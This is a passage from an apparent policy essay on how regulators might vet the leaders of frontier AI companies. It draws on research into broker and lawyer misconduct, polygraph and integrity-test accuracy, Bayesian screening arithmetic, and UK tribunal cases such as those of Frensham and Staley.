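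Uneven detection can make a past record look more predictive than it is. If regulators watch people who have offended before more closely, they will catch more of those people's later offences, even if everyone misbehaves at the same rate. Dimmock and Gerken tried to test for this. If their risk factors only made firms easier to catch, the SEC should have caught fraudulent firms with those factors sooner, but it did not. That is reassuring about the frauds in their data, but the test can't cover frauds that nobody found.

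Some people also get misconduct removed from their records. American brokers can ask arbitrators to delete a complaint from FINRA's public database, a process called expungement. In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found 6,660 such requests between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. When arbitrators decided a request on its merits, they granted it 84% of the time. Yet brokers with a past expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct.

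So the arbitrators were deleting useful warnings, and the deletions may have led to more misconduct. Arbitrators are assigned to cases at random, and some approve more deletions than others, so chance partly decides which brokers get a clean record. Honigsberg and Jacob used this to compare brokers who won deletions with similar brokers who were refused, and found evidence that those who won were more likely to offend again. Perhaps their employers and customers, seeing a clean record, watched them less closely.

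Others leave the records behind by changing industry. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, studied what happened when FINRA tightened its rules on high-risk brokers. Many left the brokerage business but kept selling financial products under insurance licences, so their departures would look like a success in FINRA's figures.

### The applicants nobody can follow

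It is hard to tell whether vetting lawyers works, because the applicants who worried regulators most never became lawyers and so have no legal careers to study.

The better bar examiners are at judging applicants with past convictions, the less predictive a conviction will look among the people they admit. Suppose two people with fraud convictions apply to the bar. The examiners admit one, who has spent ten years repaying his victims, and reject the other, who has shown no sign of change. The man they admitted has a spotless career, and a researcher who later studies the bar's files concludes that fraud convictions predict nothing, even though the examiners may have been right to reject the second applicant.

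This could in principle defend the bar's character checks against the Connecticut study's findings, but Connecticut refused too few applicants, only one or two a year. Even if all of them would have gone on to commit misconduct, admitting them would have added between four and eight people to the 152 whom the state disciplined. The checks may also have deterred some dishonest people from applying to law school, along with some who would have been good lawyers, but nobody knows how many there were of either.

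The problem is likely to be worse for financial advisers. About 27% of those who committed misconduct left the industry in the following year, roughly three times the usual rate. If the worst offenders were the most likely to leave, the yearly rates in the table understate how often advisers with a record would commit misconduct again if they had all stayed.

Individual cases don't settle how well past records predict misconduct. In the late 1990s Illinois refused to admit Matthew Hale, a white supremacist, to the bar, largely because he had devoted his life to stirring up racial hatred. He later received a 40-year sentence for trying to have a federal judge murdered. His crime doesn't prove that the examiners were right because, as Levin observes, nobody can know whether Hale would have taken a different path if Illinois had let him practise.

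The Florida lawyers are probably the closest available evidence on how rejected applicants would have behaved, since a stricter state might have rejected them. Three-quarters of them stayed out of trouble for a decade, even with officials watching. Random assignment, as in the expungement study, is a more rigorous method. If applicants are randomly assigned to strict or lenient examiners, researchers can follow the people whom a strict examiner would have refused. But this takes hundreds of cases, and AI has only a few dozen leaders.

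### What the workplace does to people

Where a person works also affects how they behave, and vetting them before they start can't detect that effect. In 2015, almost one in five advisers at the brokerage Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. The labor market tends to preserve such differences. About half of advisers lose or leave their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who leave find another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm that already employs more people with records.

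Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was about 37% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of misconduct, after allowing for factors such as the firm's size and structure. This doesn't prove that dishonest bosses make their staff dishonest, because firms that tolerate misconduct may also promote people who have committed it. But together with the finding about chief executives and luxury goods, it suggests that a leader can affect how other people in the company behave.

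Differences in where people work can also make statistics about character misleading. Connecticut lawyers from lower-ranked law schools were more likely to face discipline. Levin suggests that this is partly because they more often work alone or in small offices, where nobody else can return a client's call. Bad credit may be linked to discipline for a similar reason, since students without family money tend to have more debts and fewer offers from large firms. A regulator who treated a lower-ranked school or bad credit as a sign of bad character would be punishing people for being poor.

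### What carries over to AI leaders

These effect sizes can't be applied directly to AI. Brokers mostly get into trouble for selling unsuitable investments or misdescribing them, so we can't infer from their records that an AI executive who once misled a customer is five times as likely to plant a secret loyalty in a model. No one has ever been caught using AI to seize a country, so there are no past cases from which to learn what such a person's record looks like.

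A regulator could not quickly gather its own evidence on how well past records predict misconduct. If it vetted 50 people, and they committed misconduct as often as financial advisers do, it would see about one case every three years, so it would take decades to find out whether its judgements were better than chance.

Still, some of the findings probably carry over, because they are about people in general more than about brokers. Recent misconduct in a similar role deserves much more weight than old or private misconduct. For an AI executive, the relevant record is how they treated the board, investors, auditors and safety staff at their current or last company. If a candidate told a previous board two years ago that a product had passed tests it had failed, that should count for far more than a drink-driving conviction at 20.

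As with continuous vetting, such evidence is hard to find. Brokers have a public file because FINRA makes firms report complaints about them, but AI leaders often have no regulatory record. And if arbitrators delete useful warnings about ordinary brokers, regulators should not take much reassurance from the clean file of an executive who can afford to settle lawsuits quietly.

Even a truly clean record is weaker evidence of integrity for an AI leader than for a broker. A broker who has behaved well for 20 years has had many chances to cheat customers, but an opportunist running an AI developer may not yet have had a chance to seize power. Rhode's complaint about timing therefore applies more strongly to AI leaders than to law graduates.

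A 5% chance that a lawyer will neglect a client's case is a poor reason to refuse a licence, but the same chance that someone will abuse control of very advanced AI might be an excellent reason to give that control to someone else. To act on that reasoning, a regulator would need a trustworthy estimate of the risk, which research on past records can't provide. The research can show that one candidate is probably riskier than another. This comparison is most useful to a board choosing between several people for a job, and much less useful to a regulator deciding whether to remove a founder who already has control.

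## What tests and investigations can detect when misconduct is rare

If past records can't show which leaders would abuse control of very advanced AI, a regulator might try to test for dishonesty directly. The US government has done this for decades with the polygraph, or lie detector, which records a person's pulse, breathing and skin conductivity while they answer questions. An examiner infers from the readings whether the person is lying.

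The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the science at the request of the Department of Energy, which had begun using the polygraph on some staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The report used 57 studies to measure accuracy. All of them tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and only four went on to ask the broad questions that security screening uses. Across the 57 studies, the polygraph separated liars from truthful people "well above chance, though well below perfection".

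The reviewers expected worse results in real screening. An employee knows whether she took a file home yesterday, but she may not know whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person if she is unsure whether a vague remark to her husband counts. If the question worries her, her pulse may rise even though she is telling the truth. A spy also has good reason to practise controlling the readings.

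### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The review works through an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes 10 spies. It assumes a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.90 means a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The reviewers expected any real polygraph to be less accurate.

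Officials still have to decide how suspicious a reading must be before the person fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the sensitive setting, only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy, because the test fails about 1,600 of the 9,990 loyal staff (16%) and eight of the ten spies (80%). The strict setting passes nearly all the loyal staff and most of the spies. It gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of employees, but a test that passed everybody would be right for 99.9%.

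The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees. It said that if an agency used the polygraph anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not to action against the employee. The council also noted that the same trade-off affects any method of similar accuracy, so replacing the polygraph with interviews or a questionnaire would not avoid it.

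### Sixty AI leaders

What a regulator most needs to know about a test is its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really would commit the misconduct. It depends on three numbers. Let b be the base rate, s the share of bad actors whom the test flags, and f the share of good people whom it flags by mistake. If the regulator tests N people, it will flag N × b × s bad actors and N × (1 − b) × f good people. Dividing the first number by the total gives the answer, and N cancels out:

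positive predictive value = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator vets 60 AI leaders, three of whom (5%) would seriously abuse their position if they got the chance. The vetting process flags 60% of these bad actors and 15% of everyone else. On average, it flags 1.8 bad actors and about 8.6 other people, so about 17% of the roughly ten people flagged are bad actors.

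A leader who passes is only somewhat less likely than average to be a bad actor. About 50 leaders pass, and on average 1.2 of them are bad actors, so the probability falls from 5% to about 2.4%.

The base rate in this example is a guess, and the answer changes a great deal if the guess is wrong.

| Base rate | Leaders flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 4% |
| 5% | 10 | 17% |
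| 20% | 14 | 50% |

Nobody knows the base rate of misconduct among AI leaders, and it depends on the type of misconduct. Surely far more of them would mislead a board about a delayed product than would try to take over a country. The same vetting process could therefore be fairly informative about who would lie to a board but nearly useless for identifying who would attempt a takeover.

A regulator can make its accusations more accurate by investigating the ten flagged leaders more closely. Suppose a second inquiry confirms the suspicion for 80% of the bad actors among them and 10% of the good people. On average, two or three leaders would remain under suspicion, and 63% of the accusations would be right, but the regulator would have caught only about half of the original three bad actors.

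Two-stage screening works only if the stages make different mistakes. If both rely on the same resentful former colleague, the second adds very little. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods in this way but found no serious studies of doing so. Doctors similarly follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the polygraph has no such follow-up.

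Starting from a specific allegation helps even more. In the example, a flag is four times as probable for a bad actor as for a good person (60% against 15%), so its likelihood ratio is four. Suppose an engineer says that an executive hid a failed safety test in March, and after reading the emails, the regulator thinks the allegation has about a 50% chance of being true. Another piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of four would raise the probability to 80%, compared with 17% when the regulator was screening everybody.

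The polygraph review also found that a failed test is much less reliable when guilt is rare. With an accuracy index of 0.80 and a setting that catches half of the liars, a failed test would be right 81% of the time among criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, but only 0.4% of the time among employees of whom one in 1,000 is a spy. An AI regulator would therefore do better to investigate what happened to particular safety tests than to ask every executive whether they can be trusted.

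### When exclusion is worth it

Excluding a flagged leader may be justified even though only 17% of the flags are right. That depends on how likely the leader is to be guilty, what harm they could do, and who would replace them.

Keeping a flagged leader risks the harm they might do. Excluding them brings in a replacement, who might do the same harm, and it may also deprive the company of a good leader. Exclusion pays only if

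(flagged person's risk − replacement's risk) × harm > (1 − flagged person's risk) × cost of a wrong exclusion

In the example, a flagged leader's risk is about 17%, and a replacement who passed the same vetting has a risk of about 2.4%. Excluding the leader is worthwhile if the harm from misconduct would be at least five and a half times as bad as wrongly excluding someone. If the replacement hasn't been vetted and has the average risk of 5%, the harm must be nearly seven times as bad.

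By this standard, excluding all ten flagged leaders might well be worthwhile. It would cut the expected number of bad actors in charge from three to about one and a half, even allowing for some bad actors among the replacements. However, eight or nine honest people would lose their jobs.

High stakes lower the threshold for exclusion further. Suppose the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as a wrong exclusion, which is a modest figure for a coup or a catastrophe. A leader with a 5.1% risk should then be replaced by one with a 5% risk, and an old speeding ticket might account for that difference. The same reasoning applies to the replacement, so it can justify excluding almost anyone.

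One problem with this argument is that no vetting officer can measure risk to a tenth of a percentage point. If the estimates could be wrong by several points in either direction, a gap that small is almost no evidence of which of the two people is more dangerous.

The argument also tends to rely on the replacement being harmless. High stakes multiply the difference between the risk from the excluded person and the risk from the replacement, so if the replacement is more dangerous, exclusion does more damage the higher the stakes are. The replacement could easily be more dangerous if a government removed a founder to install a loyal ally.

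Wrongly excluding someone can also do great harm. The National Research Council made this point about the nuclear laboratories, where a falsely accused scientist might be vital to national security. In AI, the regulator might remove the one chief executive willing to delay a dangerous model.

Catastrophic stakes justify acting on less certainty than a criminal court would need, but they don't make a weak signal more reliable. A sensible compromise would be for regulators to investigate more thoroughly when the stakes are high, but exclude someone only if the investigation finds evidence about their own conduct. This would still miss opportunists with clean records.

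### Questionnaires about honesty

Employers have long used written integrity tests to predict theft and other misconduct at work. Some ask directly about dishonesty, including how common the applicant thinks theft is and whether they have ever stolen from an employer. Others disguise their purpose by asking about traits like dependability, thrill seeking and trouble with authority.

Early evidence for integrity tests looked strong. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 results from earlier research, covering more than half a million data points. It estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The tests also predicted misconduct, but they predicted general disruptive behaviour better than theft alone.

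Nearly two decades later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules about which studies to include. Across 104 studies, the correlation between test scores and job performance was only 0.15. It was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by other researchers.

The correlation with misconduct was higher, at 0.32, but it depended heavily on how researchers measured misconduct. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own misbehaviour, but 0.15 when researchers used the employer's records. At 0.15, test scores accounted for only about 2% of the variation in recorded misconduct.

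The last two figures may both be misleading. Someone who admits on an integrity test to stealing will probably admit it in a survey too, which makes the test look better than it is. Employers' records make the test look worse than it is, because they leave out thieves who were never caught. The true figure may lie between the two.

Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran complained in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that the new analysis used only part of the available data and included some scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their criteria.

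Even the more favourable figures would not justify using these tests on AI leaders. The psychologist Paul Sackett explains in *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* that the case for them depends on whether a workforce chosen with the test misbehaves less, on average, than one chosen without it. A supermarket hiring 100 cashiers from 1,000 applicants can benefit from a weak test because the test's mistakes are spread over many people and the supermarket has plenty of other applicants. A regulator deciding whether one founder may keep control of one company has neither advantage.

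Senior people may also be better at giving the desired answers. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), an earlier version of the same analysis, suggested that the tests might work less well for complex jobs, either because people in those jobs are more skilled at faking or because their dishonesty is harder to detect. The paper offered this as a hypothesis to test, but both explanations seem plausible for someone who runs an AI company and can hire a coach.

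The biggest weakness of integrity tests is that they predict different misconduct from the kind that concerns regulators of frontier AI. The 2003 polygraph review found no research linking integrity tests to the offences that worry security agencies.

### Testing for malevolence

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) proposed screening leaders for malevolent traits. They focused on four that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for gain, and narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with bold, impulsive behaviour, and sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

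Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had such traits, and Althaus and Baumann fear that a similar person with advanced AI could make their rule permanent. They acknowledge that the historical evidence is hard to interpret. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, for example, and extremist ideas or political instability may matter more than a leader's personality.

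Psychologists mostly measure these traits with interviews and questionnaires, and a candidate who enjoys manipulating people can easily work out which answers would hide it.

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a standard test for psychopathy, may also underrate the most dangerous people. Some of its 20 items cover cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, while others cover impulsiveness, angry outbursts and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people would score high on the first group and low on the second, because self-control keeps them out of trouble. Many studies of psychopaths also use prisoners, so researchers have learned most about those who were caught.

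Althaus and Baumann therefore want measures that are hard to manipulate. One option is to ask a candidate's former colleagues, although they may have been fooled by the candidate's charm or be afraid of the candidate's power. Another is to scan the candidate's brain while showing them pictures of people in pain, and check for signs of pleasure or a lack of distress. Althaus and Baumann say this would probably take substantial scientific progress. Researchers would have to develop the scan using people already diagnosed as psychopaths, who may differ from those who have avoided a diagnosis.

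Supporters can reasonably argue that such a test would be worth a lot of money and effort even if it were far from perfect. Applicants for security clearances already answer intrusive questions about their private lives, and the public might accept similar intrusion for the few people who control the most powerful AI. A test that was hard to fake would also let honest candidates show their good intentions.

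But even a test that detected a trait perfectly would sometimes be wrong about misconduct. Althaus and Baumann suspect that dark traits may be more common among business leaders than in the general population, and that a little narcissism may help an entrepreneur. A test could therefore correctly identify several of the 60 leaders as narcissists, even though none of those narcissists would ever try to seize power.

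People could also misuse the test for political ends. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely label their opponents psychopaths. An executive accused of lying to a board can offer emails and witnesses in their defense, but it is hard to see what evidence someone could offer against a suspicious brain scan.

There is little sign of progress since 2020. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, reports very little work on the topic in *Risks from malevolent actors*. A page with the same title on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists essays about what malevolence is and why measuring it might be feasible. Even if it is feasible, much work remains before regulators would have a test they could use.

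### Insiders who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years before his arrest in 1994. He passed two polygraph tests during that time. He also bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a government salary, so his finances were a much better clue to his spying than his polygraph results.

Bruce Ivins worked for many years at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases. In 2008 the FBI concluded that he was responsible for the anthrax letters that had killed five people in 2001. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

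These cases show that trusted insiders can do terrible damage, but they are weaker evidence against vetting than they seem. If everyone with access to secrets has passed a check, every traitor among them will have passed it, however good the check is. To judge whether the check works, officials would need to know how many dangerous people it has kept out.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports that the government had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications for access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, or about 0.6%. This could mean that the check was too lax, or that laboratories had already screened out unsuitable people before they applied. Nobody could tell which explanation was right without knowing how many dangerous people there were to begin with.

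Clues that helped to catch one generation of spies may not help with the next. The same report describes a study of about 170 American spies, in which money was the only motive for 74% of those who began spying in the 1980s. Among those who began in 1990 or later, it was the only motive for just one person (7%), and divided loyalties were the most common sole motive. The later group is small, but an investigator who looked mainly for debts would have missed most of it.

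After the anthrax case, the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, whether everyone who worked with the most dangerous pathogens should go through a personnel reliability programme like those at nuclear sites. The board considered psychological testing, security clearances, drug tests, credit checks and the polygraph. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) reported little evidence that any of these would identify an insider threat that existing checks of criminal and terrorism databases would miss.

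The board thought psychological tests could often detect major mental illness, but detecting malevolent intent seemed "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". Credit checks were no more promising, because the people in these laboratories ranged from students with loans to well-paid professors, and there was no objective way to judge people's reliability from their debts.

The board recommended against a national programme. It worried that intrusive checks would drive talented young scientists into other fields or countries, and that isolating the remaining researchers might increase the danger from insiders. It preferred to strengthen the existing database checks and encourage laboratory leaders to know their staff well, watch for problems and make them easy to report.

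The board's worry about recruitment also applies to AI companies, which compete for scarce talent too. The board also argued that guarding laboratories had limited value because most dangerous pathogens exist in nature. That reasoning doesn't apply to the weights of an unreleased AI model, which can't be found in nature.

The board also held screening to a stricter standard of evidence than its own preferred solution, engaged leadership. It called engaged leadership the most effective protection mainly because the people it consulted often said so. And good leadership offers little protection at an AI company if the leader is the threat.

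The 2009 report by the National Research Council gave more reason for hope about detecting trouble after someone has been hired. It found that insiders who do serious harm rarely act on impulse, and that most show warning signs beforehand. Colleagues often miss these signs unless they have had training. But research that starts with people who did harm can't show how many others displayed the same signs and did no harm. Many executives who seem angry and secretive are going through a divorce or a bad financial quarter. Such signs are a good reason to ask questions, but as with any other test, most of the people they flag can be innocent when misconduct is rare.

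### What deterrence might add

Vetting could prevent misconduct without detecting it. A dishonest person might not apply for a job that involves a thorough investigation, and someone already in the job might behave better if they expect to be investigated again. Studies of how many bad actors a test catches would measure neither effect.

The share of flags that are right can fall even when vetting works. Suppose the prospect of vetting persuades one of the three bad actors among the 60 AI leaders to resign before the process begins. The share then falls from 17% to about 12%, because there are fewer bad actors left to find. A critic could wrongly cite the lower figure as proof that vetting was failing.

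The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably had some value of this kind, even though it was poor at detection. People sometimes confess during a test because they believe the machine will expose them. The effect may depend entirely on that belief, because the council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than an inert machine that people think is real.

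An agency can therefore set its polygraph so that almost nobody fails and still deter some spies, as long as they don't know how lenient it is. A public regulator would have trouble keeping that secret. If it tested a few dozen famous people, everyone would soon notice that nobody ever failed, and published research on the test's accuracy would weaken the deterrent further.

Investigations can deter people more honestly because they do uncover misconduct. A chief executive who knows that officials will interview the safety team privately every year takes a real risk by telling the board that a failed test went well. The deterrent should still work if the interview methods are public, because knowing them would not make it much easier to keep a dozen engineers quiet.

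Nobody has measured how large any of these effects would be. The polygraph review found many anecdotes about confessions but no direct scientific evidence of the benefits. A regulator would need to compare misconduct among similar groups of leaders with and without vetting to study deterrence properly, but there are too few frontier AI developers for that.

An intrusive process with a high rate of false alarms may also deter honest people from taking the job. Deterrence may still be worthwhile if one good candidate withdraws for each dishonest one, but it looks much less attractive if ten do.

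People may also trust the process too much. The 2009 report on pathogens gives the example of a company that introduces an integrity test, assumes it has solved its theft problem and switches off the security cameras, after which theft goes up. A board might stop asking to see safety results because the regulator has approved the chief executive. Even a fairly good process would miss some bad actors, and the board would have given up a check that might have caught them.

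Deterrence is also likely to fail with opportunists. They have no reason to fear vetting until they think of seizing power, and by then they may expect to be beyond the regulator's reach.

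## How adjudicators weigh disputed evidence about character

A regulator learns more from investigating a specific allegation than from testing every executive for honesty, but the evidence is often ambiguous. For example, investigators vetting the chief executive of an AI developer might find four worrying things in his past.

A former head of safety says the executive being vetted told her in a corridor to leave a failed test out of a report to the board. He says the conversation never happened. The regulator has to decide which of them to believe, or accept that it can't tell.

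He also once emailed the board that a model "has been through safety review" when the review was still under way. Everyone agrees on what he wrote, so more witnesses to the email would add nothing. The regulator needs to know whether he meant to mislead, which depends on what he knew that day and how people at the company used the phrase.

Suppose a man being considered to run an AI company was convicted of drink-driving three years ago. Nobody disputes or excuses the offence, but it may have no bearing on how he would do the job. The regulator needs a reason to connect the two before counting the conviction against him.

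Finally, at 25 he inflated his first company's sales figures to get a loan. This was dishonest and clearly relevant, but he is now 47. He confessed to the lender and repaid the money, and as far as anyone knows, he has not inflated figures again despite many chances to do so. The regulator has to judge whether he has changed.

Counting these as four marks against him would be a mistake. If the corridor conversation never happened and the email was careless, only a driving offence and a lie from 22 years ago remain. But the conversation and the email could also support each other, since both concern what he told a board about safety.

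### Testing a disputed story

An adjudicator would first ask whether the source was present. The former head of safety was there, in the corridor. A colleague she told about it that evening can't confirm what the chief executive said, only that she didn't invent the story months later, after he had fired her.

If she is suing the company, she may gain from being believed. But the chief executive has at least as much to gain from denying her account, and people sometimes have a grievance against their boss because the boss wronged them.

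Documents from the time are usually better evidence than anyone's memory. In *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), an Upper Tribunal ruling about a former head of Barclays, Staley's chief of staff testified that she could not have deleted a certain sentence from a document, because she believed the sentence was true. When the original turned up, she accepted that she must have deleted it. The tribunal thought she was honest throughout. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the judge also saw little to gain from four more witnesses, partly because documents already covered the ground.

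Repetition can help adjudicators interpret ambiguous wording. A single email that overstates the progress of a safety review may be the result of haste, but five such emails are harder to explain that way, because a careless writer should sometimes understate the progress too.

Adjudicators also ask whether the person was candid when first questioned, and British tribunals give this a great deal of weight.

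### Ten accounts with one origin

Likelihood ratios show why the number of accusers can mislead. To update a probability, an adjudicator can express it as odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the chief executive gave the order in the corridor, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the former head of safety's account is three times as probable if the chief executive gave the order as it is if he didn't. The odds become 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

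If nine other people heard the accused give the order and each reports it independently, the regulator can multiply the odds that he did by three for each report. But if all nine heard the story from his accuser, they would repeat it whether or not it was true. Their accounts then raise the odds only slightly, by showing that people who know her found her believable.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that he gave the order |
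|---|---|---|
| One account | 3 | 25% |
| Ten accounts that all come from her | About 4 | About 31% |
| Three independent accounts | 27 | 75% |
| Ten independent accounts | 59,049 | Over 99.9% |

The ratios are invented, but three independent witnesses would beat ten people repeating one story under most plausible assumptions.

Accounts can also lack independence even when nobody has copied anyone else. Ten people who lost their jobs in the same round of redundancies may share a grudge, and former colleagues who discuss an incident for years may come to remember it the same way. Praise has the same problem. If eight directors call the chief executive honest but know about the company's safety tests only from him, their judgment of his honesty about those tests relies on his own account.

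Silence is also evidence, but its value depends on whether people are free to speak. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no former employee would publicly accuse a chief executive who regularly misled staff of doing so, and a 90% chance that none would accuse one who didn't. Silence is then three times as likely if he didn't regularly mislead staff, and would lower the estimated probability that he did from 50% to 25%.

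Now suppose everyone who left had signed a non-disclosure agreement, which protects confidential information, or a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. The chance of silence might then be 90% if he misled people and 98% if he didn't, so silence would lower the probability that he misled people only from 50% to about 48%. A regulator should find out what former staff have signed before it treats their silence as evidence in his favor. It should also interview them privately and, if the law lets them speak to officials despite the agreement, tell them so in writing.

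### Who loses a tie

If adjudicators can't establish what happened in a disputed incident, the case is decided by the burden and standard of proof, which differ considerably between adjudication systems.

Candidates for a US security clearance have to overcome any doubt. In hearings for contractors' staff, the government must first produce evidence for the facts a candidate disputes, but the candidate still has to show that a clearance is justified. Applicants for casino licenses also bear the burden of proof, and in New Jersey they must prove their good character by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

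In British financial regulation, a candidate for a senior post also bears the burden of proof. But if the regulators later want to ban or fine him, they have to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it more likely happened than not.

The table shows what would probably happen to the chief executive if the decision depended entirely on the corridor conversation, although real adjudicators rarely put numbers on their doubts.

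| Decision | Who has to prove their case | 30% chance he gave the order | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance | Candidate | Refused | Refused |
| New Jersey casino licence | Applicant | Refused | Refused |
| UK approval for a senior financial post | Candidate | Approved | Refused |
| UK ban from financial services | Regulator | No ban | No ban |

A more serious allegation does not automatically need stronger evidence under the British standard. The Upper Tribunal said that an inherently improbable event may take better evidence to prove, but that serious misconduct is not necessarily improbable. An AI leader's secret plan to seize power is both serious and improbable, so it may take better evidence to prove. Misleading a board about a safety test is also serious, but it is ordinary enough that a few good documents should prove it.

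An AI regulator could sensibly copy the British split, in which candidates must prove they are fit for a post but the regulator must prove its case for removing someone. A founder who is wrongly removed may lose a company, which is worse than the lost opportunity of a wrongly rejected candidate. The split would also make it harder for a government with a grudge to act on mere suspicion. The drawback is that existing founders, who are often the most powerful people in the industry, would get the most protection.

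### A private offence

The Upper Tribunal, which rehears disputed decisions by the FCA, dealt with real misconduct of doubtful relevance in *Jon Frensham v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2021). The case concerned a financial adviser who ran a small firm on his own. In March 2016 police arrested him over his contact with a girl he had met through a website for adults. She was 16 but had told him she was 18, and he was never charged. The police released him on bail, on condition that he had no unsupervised contact with anyone under 18 unless a parent knew about the investigation and agreed.

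That September, while still on bail, he sent sexual messages to someone who had told him she was 15, and travelled two hours to meet her. She was an adult who had tricked him into the meeting. A jury convicted him of attempting to meet a child after grooming, and he received a suspended prison sentence. In 2020 the FCA decided to ban him from financial services.

The tribunal in Frensham's case had never considered a ban based on a crime that involved neither dishonesty nor the person's work. It borrowed a rule from cases about solicitors, under which private conduct counts only if it "realistically touches on" the practice of the profession. Frensham had clearly shown a lack of personal integrity, but the FCA still had to connect that to his job.

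The FCA argued that a man who would exploit a child might exploit vulnerable clients. The tribunal called this link "speculative and unconvincing". The FCA had offered no psychological or criminological evidence for it, and had let Frensham go on advising clients for four years after his conviction, apparently without problems. The tribunal had more sympathy with the FCA's other argument, that the public would lose confidence in the industry, but about two-thirds of his clients had stayed, some of them knowing what he had done. If the FCA had relied on the conviction alone, the tribunal would probably have told it to reconsider.

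Frensham lost because of what he did around the offence. He had knowingly ignored his bail conditions, reasoning that he had done nothing criminal the first time. He didn't tell the FCA about either arrest, or that his firm had nobody to run it for several weeks while he was in custody. Later he failed to mention that his professional body was investigating him, had not renewed a certificate he needed to give advice, and had decided to expel him.

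Each time, he had a reason why the FCA did not need to know. The tribunal said that this was for the FCA to decide. It concluded that he had repeatedly put his own interests before his duty to be open and still did not understand why that was wrong. It added that, in its experience, the crime itself is often less damaging than how the person deals with the consequences.

This reasoning is partly circular. If an arrest has no bearing on someone's fitness for a job, it is hard to see why keeping quiet about it should end their career. A regulator that couldn't connect a private matter to the job could punish the silence instead. The ban is easier to defend because some of what Frensham hid mattered directly to his clients, whose only adviser was in prison. An AI regulator could avoid much of this problem by publishing a list of what leaders must report.

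### A letter about a friendship

Jes Staley was chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021. In an earlier job at JPMorgan, he got to know the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a client of the bank. Epstein was convicted of sex offences in 2008 and arrested again in July 2019 on sex trafficking charges. The FCA then asked Barclays' chairman for written assurance that the bank was comfortable about any association between Staley and Epstein.

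Barclays replied that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before" he joined the bank. Staley had approved a near-final draft of the reply. A month later JPMorgan told the FCA that it had found documents about the friendship, and the FCA obtained the emails. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. The case was only about whether he had misled his regulator, and the FCA did not allege that he had taken part in Epstein's crimes or known about them.

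The dispute over "close" was mostly about how to interpret agreed facts. The two men had exchanged more than 1,200 emails between 2008 and 2012, and in one Staley called Epstein his "most cherished friend". Staley argued that the relationship was professional and that he wrote warmly to everyone. Barclays' chairman supported him on this, saying Staley sent "extraordinarily affectionate emails to lots of people".

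If Staley really wrote to everyone like this, the affectionate language would be almost no evidence about his relationship with Epstein, with a likelihood ratio close to one. The Upper Tribunal therefore looked at emails he had sent to other business contacts. He had called one of them a "soul mate", but the tribunal found nothing as warm as his messages to Epstein, one of which compared the two men to Greek soldiers standing shoulder to shoulder.

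The tribunal gave even more weight to the secrets Staley had shared. He had told Epstein about confidential deals at JPMorgan and, in 2015, about the progress of his application to Barclays. The tribunal thought he would have confided such things only to someone he trusted completely. It also rejected the idea that a friendship based on business can't be close. Staley admitted under cross-examination that he "misspoke" when he denied having a close relationship.

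Staley argued that the date of their last "contact" meant the date they last met in person. The tribunal accepted that the last proven meeting, in April 2015, was well before he started at Barclays that December. Emails showed that the two had arranged to meet again in July, but the tribunal did not count that meeting because there was no evidence that it took place. However, they had emailed and spoken by phone until late October, and Staley eventually conceded that the ordinary meaning of "contact" includes calls and emails.

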